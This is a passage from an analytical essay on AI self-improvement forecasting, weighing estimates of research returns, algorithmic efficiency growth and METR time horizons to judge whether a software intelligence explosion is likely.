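Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar boundary by asking whether a small extra gain in AI's research ability grows or fades over successive rounds of development. The answer depends on a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

Reproduction number = closure × recursive gain ÷ frontier hardening

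Recursive gain is how much a more capable AI could speed up research. Frontier hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. Closure is the fraction of the possible speedup that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. In Jones's law, with capability measured as the logarithm of efficiency, recursive gain is λ and hardening is β, so the reproduction number at full closure is r.

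Closure can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r is 1.2 and closure is 0.8, a fifth of the speedup is lost between one system and the next, which is enough to bring the reproduction number below one, to 0.96. Closure can be high with people still in the process. A laboratory where staff quickly check and adopt good ideas from AI could have higher closure than an autonomous system whose ideas mostly fail when tested.

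Money, chips and staff can speed up development without raising r. Compute appears in the growth-rate equation only as a multiplier in front of efficiency. If a company doubles its research compute once and λ is 0.6, every doubling of efficiency takes about a third less time. With an r of 1.2, the singularity then arrives in a little over three years instead of about five. But with an r of 0.8, each doubling still takes 11% longer than the last.

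This separation is clearer in the model than it would be in a real laboratory. Burtsev acknowledges that extra compute might also increase closure or recursive gain, for instance by letting a company test more of its AI's ideas. New chips would then raise the multiplier as well as the speed.

A self-improvement loop whose reproduction number stays below one still saves time. In one of Burtsev's simulations, such a loop brings AI to the level he labels superintelligence after 74 years instead of 96. He chose the settings for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts.

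The feedback loop may also extend beyond a single company. Suppose that each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other, which learns from it. Each laboratory's own multiplier is below one, but equal gains at both lead to further gains 1.1 times as large at both. Burtsev derives the general result for any number of laboratories. An estimate based on one company's internal data could therefore miss self-amplifying progress across the industry, if companies share or copy enough of one another's discoveries.

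### Matching the notations

In this section, r means the returns to research, as it does in work by Erdil and colleagues and by Forethought. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses r for the exponent of efficiency after AI takes over the labor, 1 + λ − β. In this simple case, that exponent equals Cunningham and colleagues' total elasticity.

| Quantity | First case (λ 0.6, β 0.5) | Second case (λ 0.6, β 0.75) |
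|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Three-factor product, if AI does all the research | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Reproduction number at full closure | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Exponent of efficiency, 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Total elasticity | 1.1 | 0.85 |

All five measures cross one at the same point, where λ equals β, but in both cases the exponent and the total elasticity are closer to one than the returns to research are. So an r of 1.1 in one paper can describe the same process as an r of 1.2 in another. The ratio is easier to estimate from past data, while the exponent directly shows how quickly the doubling time changes.

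### When the multiplier changes

In Jones's law, λ and β are constants, but the strength of a loop can change as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training method with two necessary steps, where AI can improve only the second. Suppose each step initially uses half the compute. A 1% improvement in the second step then raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once AI has made that step nine times as efficient, the step uses only a tenth of the compute the method now needs, and another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by just 0.1%. The loop has then lost four-fifths of its strength, even if AI is still as good at improving the second step.

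A multiplier that stays above one forever doesn't guarantee a singularity either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case where efficiency, A, improves at a rate proportional to A × log A, which could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their numbers grew. The total elasticity stays above one but approaches it as efficiency rises. Growth keeps accelerating, yet efficiency is finite on every date. A measured elasticity above one is therefore evidence that progress is accelerating now, but predicting what happens later requires an assumption about how the elasticity will change.

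The distinction between infinite and accelerating growth matters less in a real takeoff than in the mathematics, because physical limits would constrain both. How far the multiplier rises above one, and how much AI improves before the multiplier falls back, matter more.

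## Would more efficient algorithms be enough?

Efficiency is the best-studied optimization target, largely because it fits Jones's law well. If each AI researcher needs less compute, more of them can run on the same chips. Efficiency is also easier to measure than intelligence, since computing has standard units.

### Training a model and running it

Training efficiency is how little computing it takes to produce a model of a given ability, and running efficiency is how little it takes to use the model. Running efficiency speeds up the loop directly, because it determines how many AI researchers can run on a chip. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that replacing research labor with efficiency in Jones's law is exact only for running efficiency. For training efficiency, it works only if a model trained with twice the computing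 does as much research as two of the original models, and there is very little data on that.

More efficient training still helps, because a company can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model, finish training sooner or run more experiments. But none of these adds copies of an existing AI researcher.

A new method can reduce the computing needed to train a model without reducing the computing needed to run it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) multiplied by the amount of training data. If a new method lets a model learn the same things from half as much text, training takes half as much computing, but the finished model is just as big and takes just as much computing to run. The savings can also differ in size. The language model DistilBERT was trained to imitate a larger model, BERT, and according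 to Epoch AI it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. But it had only 40% fewer parameters, so if the computing needed to run a model is proportional to its parameters, DistilBERT takes only 40% less computing to run than BERT.

In image recognition, the two rates have been much closer. Forethought cites measurements by OpenAI in which the computing needed to run a model of fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the computing needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In both cases, efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Most of the evidence on language models concerns training, so using it to predict the number of AI researchers means assuming that running efficiency keeps pace.

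### How fast efficiency has risen

The usual estimate is that algorithms for language models become three times as efficient each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of this figure. It compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. Ho and colleagues used a scaling law, a formula in which prediction errors shrink as a model gets more parameters and more data. They let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, and found the rate of increase that best matched the scores. They estimated that the computing needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, which people usually round to three.

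Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues warned that their data contained no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain. They also estimated that the physical computing used for training grew about a million-fold over the same years. More of the progress therefore came from extra chips, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without them.

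The study's figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason through a problem before answering. In February 2026, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, wrote for Epoch AI that his rough best guess for all of training was now about tenfold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

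Ho had good reason to be modest. One common method is to pick a capability level, find models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. With only a few models, the resulting estimate can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold per year. Statistical models avoid such results by relying on more assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

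OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this, Ho estimated that algorithms became two to five times more efficient each year. This single comparison is decent evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't favor an estimate of tenfold per year over one of threefold.

For running efficiency, the best evidence comes from prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold per year. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and from competition cutting profit margins, rather than from better algorithms. To remove these effects, they looked only at open models, which any company can download and sell access to, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold per year. Tadepalli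 (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports their estimate of 3.2-fold for a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and notes that it rests on a small number of open models over a short period.

Even the corrected figure may be somewhat high for a loop on fixed chips. A developer can make a small model better by training it for longer than usual, which lowers the price of running a model of a given quality but uses more computing in training. Neither of the corrections by Gundlach and colleagues removes this effect.

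So the tenfold estimate applies to training, and the best estimate for running a model is still about threefold. Companies also haven't used their savings mainly to run more copies of the same model. While the price of achieving a given score fell, the price of running the latest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. A company that always assigned its newest model to research could end up with fewer but better AI researchers per chip than the year before.

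### From a growth rate to the returns to research

When growth is steady, r is the number of times efficiency doubles divided by the number of times research inputs double over the same period. If both triple in a year, each doubles 1.58 times, so r is 1.0. If efficiency grows tenfold (3.32 doublings) while inputs triple, r is 2.1.

Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's inputs grew a little over threefold per year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold per year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because that was about its share of the research budget.

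But one company's staff and compute may not be the right inputs. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% per year, according to Tadepalli. The table shows how much the choice of inputs matters.

| Research inputs | Growth per year | r if efficiency triples | r if efficiency grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 5.3 | 11 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.34-fold | 1.3 | 2.7 |
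| OpenAI's staff and compute | about 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3.7-fold | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Counting the whole sector's staff instead of only OpenAI's changes r more than assuming tenfold instead of threefold progress. A reasonable argument for the broader measure is that OpenAI often builds on academic research, and language models use residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. A reasonable argument for the narrower measure, which Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, is that ideas from outside the big companies may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of a frontier model.

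Using headcount alone has the opposite problem. If researchers made faster progress because each had more chips for experiments every year, an estimate based on headcount attributes the chips' contribution to the researchers. Counting compute as well as OpenAI's staff lowers r from 1.3 to 1.0 at threefold progress, which is enough to remove the acceleration.

### Published estimates

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for the chess program Stockfish. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. This let them estimate λ and β separately, at 0.39 and 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83.

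For their other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and the number of researchers publishing on the subject. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it using this one observation. Ho and Whitfill later did the same for language models, using the number of published papers as the input.

Forethought's range relies more on judgment. It draws on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and on a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Their median efficiency improved by 28% per year while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by about 7%, which suggests an r of around 4, though Forethought advises treating this figure with particular caution. It then raises its estimate because post-training multiplies the gains from better training, and because efficiency figures don't fully capture new capabilities.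 Each effect might double r, but Forethought didn't measure either.

| Source | Field | Measure of inputs | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
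| Erdil and colleagues | Logic (SAT) solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | Mixed | – | 1–4 |

The range for chess is a 95% interval, and the other ranges with a central value are 90% intervals. Two recent figures are close to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 from running efficiency and staff numbers, and a 2025 simulation by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2.

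Most of the central estimates are above one, which is some evidence that efficiency gains could sustain themselves. But most of the intervals include values below one, and the estimates aren't independent. The two computer vision estimates use nearly the same data, and Forethought's range partly summarizes other rows.

The fields are also imperfect stand-ins for AI research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the computer vision data measure training efficiency and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Neither measures the compute needed to run a model. The data for chess programs, linear programming and logic solvers come closer, since they measure how quickly a program solves a problem, but their values of r range from 0.83 to 3.54. Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because its data are the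 best, and calls it weak evidence against a self-sustaining loop. Chess programs are very different from language models, so this evidence is weak in either direction.

### When growth isn't steady

The simple ratio can also be misleading, as the Stockfish data show. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% per year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, which would put chess far above the threshold, but the full analysis of the same data gives 0.83.

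The ratio is reliable only if efficiency has been growing at a constant rate. It is too low if progress sped up during the period, because inputs were growing faster than steady progress required, and too high if progress slowed down. Random jumps also add error, as when Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 after its developers gave it a small neural network for judging positions.

We have no series for language models as detailed as Stockfish's, so nobody can run the same check. Ho and Whitfill had to assume constant progress, and they consider the evidence for it quite weak. They suggest that reasoning models may have accelerated progress, in which case a ratio of averages would underestimate r. We have no particular reason to expect the threefold overestimate from chess to carry over, but errors of that size are clearly possible.

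Published estimates of r for language models assume threefold progress rather than the newer tenfold rate. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho argued that correcting this makes an explosion seem much more likely. With the same growth in inputs, going from threefold to tenfold would multiply r by 2.1, raising the estimate of 1.89 to about 4. But Ho wasn't sure how fast progress had been before companies started putting so much effort into post-training. If the tenfold rate is recent, it has to be paired with recent growth in inputs, which was very fast. The tenfold rate also describes training, so it doesn't show that the number of AI researchers a chip can run grows tenfold.

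All of these estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. Forethought lowers its range from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to account for a fixed supply of chips, so the threshold now falls well inside it.

### Better algorithms or better data?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. He sees few truly algorithmic improvements with a massive impact in recent years. The main ones were reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check and an extra stage of training on selected material, and both depend heavily on good datasets. He considers most other changes, such as better ways of dividing a model into specialized parts, minor compared with better data.

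A lot of evidence supports this. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now process the text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue as of August 2025.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared progress in model design with progress in data. For model design, it compared GPT-2, released in 2019, with the much newer OLMo-2. For data, it compared OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses more sophisticated filtering. At first glance, the result suggests that better data explains most of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2024, but the write-up cautions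 against taking this at face value.

The 2024 estimate of threefold progress can't settle the question because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged, their method doesn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Still, they measured how well models predict ordinary text, and data aimed at particular tasks should help less with that than with exam questions or programming problems. The objection is therefore probably more serious for the faster estimates, which mostly rely on benchmarks. Some of the benchmark gains may come from training on material that resembles the tests, which would improve a model's scores more than its ability to do research.

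Some of the savings are also partly due to how researchers count computing. When a small model learns from a larger one, as DistilBERT did, they usually count only the computing used to train the small one and leave out what it took to train the larger one. Copying a larger model's abilities takes less computing than developing them from scratch, but it doesn't produce a model more capable than any before it. A company running a self-improvement loop on a fixed set of chips would have to train the larger model too.

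However, data can't easily explain all of the progress. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a few design changes save far more computing in large models than in small ones, which is another possible explanation. Ho thinks both matter but isn't convinced that either is large enough to account for the measured progress.

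If Millidge is mostly right, the estimates of r leave out an important input. Paper and staff counts don't include the people data companies pay to write and grade training examples. If spending on data grew faster than the inputs researchers counted, total inputs grew faster than the estimates assume, and the true r is lower. Ho and Whitfill say they could become less confident in a software intelligence explosion if they learned that most progress came from data.

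But they also reply that AI systems can improve data. They can filter text, check answers, write more varied problems and help build the simulated tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. In that case, better data is another product of AI research and can be part of the self-improvement loop. The reply is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is correct. Where only an experienced person can judge the result, a company still has to pay for that person's time, and making its AI cheaper to run doesn't give the company more of that time.

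## Must problem-solving capacity rise as well?

Halving the cost of running an AI gives a company twice as many AI researchers, but each can still do only what the original could. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes the accelerating growth of this workforce as a labor explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

Jones's law treats research labor as a single total, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, finds that implausible. The law implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

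*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests treating the efficiency models as something like a lower bound on how quickly AI could improve. An AI could always work on raising its intelligence instead, and the best path presumably includes some of both. But this holds only if AI can already do all of the research. If it can't, adding all labor into a single total overestimates progress, because it counts extra copies as contributing to work that none of them can do.

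### The trouble with a scale for intelligence

Modeling intelligence directly would require a number for it, and the choice of number can change the answer. Chess programs, for example, have improved steadily in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of winning. The percentage growth of A in Jones's law would therefore be falling if A were measured by Elo but constant if it were measured by the odds.

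Measuring progress in Elo or in odds gives the same answer about whether it leads to a singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The choice can still affect whether growth is faster than exponential.

In other pairs of measures, only one reaches a singularity. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 10 tasks, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. The average number of tasks per mistake grows tenfold each time, while the success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the mistakes stop altogether, the first measure becomes infinite and the second reaches 100%, without anything physically impossible happening.

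The time horizon, the best-known measure of AI capability, works somewhat like the average run between mistakes. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They noted that an AI with an infinite horizon could complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long, but wouldn't be arbitrarily capable. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience if the test tasks didn't require them.

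Tadepalli's model avoids the problem by defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, rather than scoring intelligence. Unlike an abstract score, this share directly affects research.

### Research as a set of tasks

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of which people can do and some of which AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work one unit of compute does on the tasks AI can do, so efficiency multiplied by compute gives the total AI labor, measured in researchers. The company has a fixed number of chips and a fixed human staff, and it assigns both to tasks so that as much research as possible gets done.

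The tasks are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what more of the others can achieve. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. When σ is zero, research requires its tasks in fixed proportions. At higher values, extra work on one task partly makes up for too little on another. Once σ reaches one, the tasks that only people can do no longer limit research.

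A σ of 0.5 makes the formula simple:

Research output = 1 ÷ [α²/X + (1−α)²/L]

Here α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, X is the supply of AI labor and L is the number of human researchers. The formula applies when there is enough AI labor that people work only on the tasks AI can't do. Otherwise, people help with the AI's tasks too, and output is X + L. The table shows the results for a company with 100 human researchers, whose output without AI would be 100.

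| AI labor | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labor a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, doesn't quite double output, and no amount of AI labor can raise output above 400. The human half of the work becomes the bottleneck. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is why efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion.

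Increasing capability alone doesn't work either. If AI labor stays at 100, raising AI's share of the tasks from 50% to 99% adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover almost twice as many tasks. The people whom AI could have replaced go back to helping with tasks that it can do but has too little computing power for.

In this model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate without limit. When that share falls to 1%, each remaining task can get 100 times as much human attention as before. If σ is zero, this would raise the ceiling on research 100-fold. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling would rise 10,000-fold, because abundant AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work.

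### Two conditions

Tadepalli puts this research output into Jones's law in place of the number of researchers. The letter A now stands for a general level of AI technology, and each 1% rise in A does two things. It raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ% (mu). With λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, as before, a software intelligence explosion requires both of these:

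Efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

Capability returns = λμ ÷ [(1−σ)β] > 1

Efficiency returns are the r of earlier sections, applied to the cost of running a model. They are the number of times AI labor doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of research. The ceiling is the output when AI labor is unlimited, shown in the bottom row of the table.

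In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines the pace of progress. If efficiency returns were 3 and capability returns were 0.8, progress would eventually slow down as though efficiency returns were also 0.8. But a company whose output is still far below its ceiling could accelerate for some time first. In the 90% column, for example, going from 100 to 10,000 units of AI labor raises output almost 28-fold without AI learning any new tasks.

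An AI that optimized only its own running costs, or only the range of things it can do, would therefore stall at some point. Tadepalli assumes that both improve in fixed proportion to A, but a real company, or an AI directing its own research, could move effort to whichever was holding progress back.

### From task length to capability

Estimating capability returns requires knowing how quickly the share of AI research tasks that only humans can do is shrinking, but no public list shows which tasks those are. Anthropic has sorted its own model research and development into 378 categories and rated how automated each is, but it published only totals. Tadepalli uses task length instead, assuming that an AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.

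To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This time indicates how difficult the tasks are, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

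In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Tadepalli uses the 131-day figure, which is almost a sevenfold increase per year.

A longer horizon automates more work only if there are tasks of the newly covered lengths. Tadepalli assumes that task lengths have a Pareto tail, which means that above some length, each doubling reduces the share of working hours in still longer tasks by the same factor. The tail index, k, sets that factor. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so about 40% of the share remains after each doubling. If tasks beyond the AI's horizon take up 40% of all research hours, one doubling of the horizon lowers this to 16%, and a second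 to 6.5%.

Better software accounts for only part of this growth, because companies also used far more computing to train each new model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the software share. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the time horizon rises roughly regularly with training compute. Together with the growth in compute, this relationship implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient per year. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold per year, so software contributed 46% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

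These are the inputs, with growth rates given as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tail index of task lengths (k) | 1.31 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold per year) |
| 1 − σ, with a σ of 0.61 from *GATE* | 0.39 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold per year) |

Capability returns are then:

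(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

These rounded inputs give 3.47, and Tadepalli reports 3.45. The top line comes to 1.16, so software progress alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% per year. Dividing by 0.39 converts this into growth of the ceiling on research, and dividing by 0.86 compares that growth with the growth in staff that produced it.

Efficiency returns are simpler to calculate. They are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17, based on the fall in the price of running open models, corrected for cheaper hardware. The other half is split among estimates for training efficiency in language models (0.99), training efficiency in image recognition (0.92), and the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on a model's size (0.09).

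Only the price estimate concerns the cost of running a model, and on its own it would give efficiency returns of 1.36. Averaging it with the others is a reasonable precaution because it covers so few models, but the 0.09 estimate lowers the average a lot. One argument for including the 0.09 is that savings that appear only when models get bigger might not continue on a fixed supply of chips. But that estimate leaves out improvements that made today's large models cheaper to train, so the efficiency returns may well be somewhat higher than 1.07.

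### Both conditions in 49% of simulations

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew each of the six inputs at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

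The 49% is how often the conditions hold in the simulation, across ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli rightly warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The simulation assumes that the model is correct and doesn't weight values by how plausible they are. For example, it draws σ evenly from 0 to 0.83 only because nobody has measured σ for AI labor and human researchers.

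The figure is also close to half mostly because the central estimate of efficiency returns is close to one. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. If Tadepalli had used only the price estimate, the efficiency condition would have held in roughly three-quarters of draws instead of 56%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove only 24%.

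The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Growth in staff is hard to measure and made a big difference to r in the last section, but it can't affect this comparison because it appears in the denominator of both returns.

But the gap between them is probably smaller than the values 3.45 and 1.07 suggest. The median capability returns in the simulation were only 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below the central values than above them. The next table changes one or two inputs and keeps the rest the same.

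| Change | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days instead of 131 | 2.3 |
| Software's share is 0.31 instead of 0.46 | 2.3 |
| k is 0.52 instead of 1.31 | 1.4 |
| σ is 0 instead of 0.61 | 1.4 |
| k is 0.52 and σ is 0 | 0.5 |

No single change brings capability returns below one, but a low k together with a low σ does. Both values are within Tadepalli's ranges.

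If efficiency is the tighter constraint, companies can partly respond by training smaller models for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that training a model with ten to a hundred times more computing cuts the computing needed to run it to about a tenth. This could raise the number of AI researchers once, but it can't go on forever with a fixed supply of chips.

### Is there a steady tail of longer tasks?

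Tadepalli estimated the tail index from only 15 tasks. METR had timed people on 96, and these were the ones that took more than four hours. Starting the fit at two hours instead gives an index of 0.73, and starting at one hour gives 0.52. With a true Pareto tail, the index would be about the same wherever the fit started.

Part of the rise probably comes from how METR built its tests. Paying professionals to spend weeks on a task is expensive, and METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more. The longest measured time was 18.5 hours. Leaving out the longest tasks makes them look rarer than they are, which raises both the index and capability returns.

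The share of research time spent on long tasks depends heavily on the choice of index. In the sample, tasks of more than four hours take up 74% of working hours. Extending the tail from there with an index of 1.31 implies that tasks longer than a working month take up only 0.6% of research hours, compared with 11% for an index of 0.52. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so 0.6% could be right if most research consists of short jobs that one person can hand to another. But it seems low for a field in which a researcher might spend half a year working out why a training method fails.

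Two other datasets give reassuring indexes of 1.34 and 1.87, but neither is much evidence about the length of research projects. The first covers jobs across the whole economy, and the second comes from a study that asked programmers to submit tasks of two hours or less.

### Does length capture what makes research hard?

Tadepalli's sharp cutoff at the time horizon is also a simplification. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So something other than length makes tasks hard for AI. If it is common in research, the human-only share could stop shrinking while the horizon keeps rising.

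Judgment is the obvious candidate for a capability that may be lagging. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented a new round of METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a real part of AI research, so this failure counts more against the capability condition than failure on an artificial puzzle would. But these results are from one point in time, and the condition depends on how fast AI is improving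 at such work.

In the worst case for capability, people would have to do 10% of research tasks forever. Capability returns would then fall toward zero, and there would be no self-sustaining explosion. But research output could still rise to 100 times that of the human staff (see the 90% column of the earlier table). With a λ of 0.6, this would speed up progress about sixteenfold before ideas became harder to find and progress began to slow, which could be enough for a fast takeoff.

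The writer Ramez Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests, because real work is messier. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

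Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns depends on how fast horizons grow. If horizons on real research tasks were a tenth as long as on the benchmark but doubled just as often, the estimate would be the same. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, even though the horizons themselves were very different. Capability returns would fall to one only if growth were about three and a half times slower, with the horizon doubling every 15 months instead of every four. With a lower k, a much smaller slowdown would be enough.

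Companies may also have trained their models for the kind of work METR tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning exercises, which developers were already targeting for other reasons. Progress on those tasks could overstate progress on research in general, though machine learning exercises do resemble part of what AI researchers do.

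The trend has become harder to measure with newer models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. A few months later, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Tadepalli's growth rate comes from models released before these two, so this problem doesn't affect it, but it also can't show whether the horizon kept growing at the same rate.

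### Better work or more of it

Tadepalli separates the ability to do a task from the resources needed to do it, but treats quality as a form of efficiency within each task. An AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately with a fraction of the resources. The objection about Radford and the students therefore applies again on a smaller scale.

The assumption is fine for some tasks. If a company wants a piece of code to run faster, it can have a hundred cheap copies of an AI each write a version and then keep the fastest, since a computer can check the results. But when the company is choosing a research direction for the next six months, a hundred mediocre proposals are no substitute for an excellent one if nobody can tell how good a proposal is without trying it.

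This could make the model too pessimistic. An AI with much better research judgment than any person might get several times as much progress from the same number of researchers and chips, and some forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on that. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves this possibility out. In principle it would count as a gain in efficiency, but the efficiency estimates track the price of reaching a fixed test score, so they don't measure how much better the work is than the test requires.

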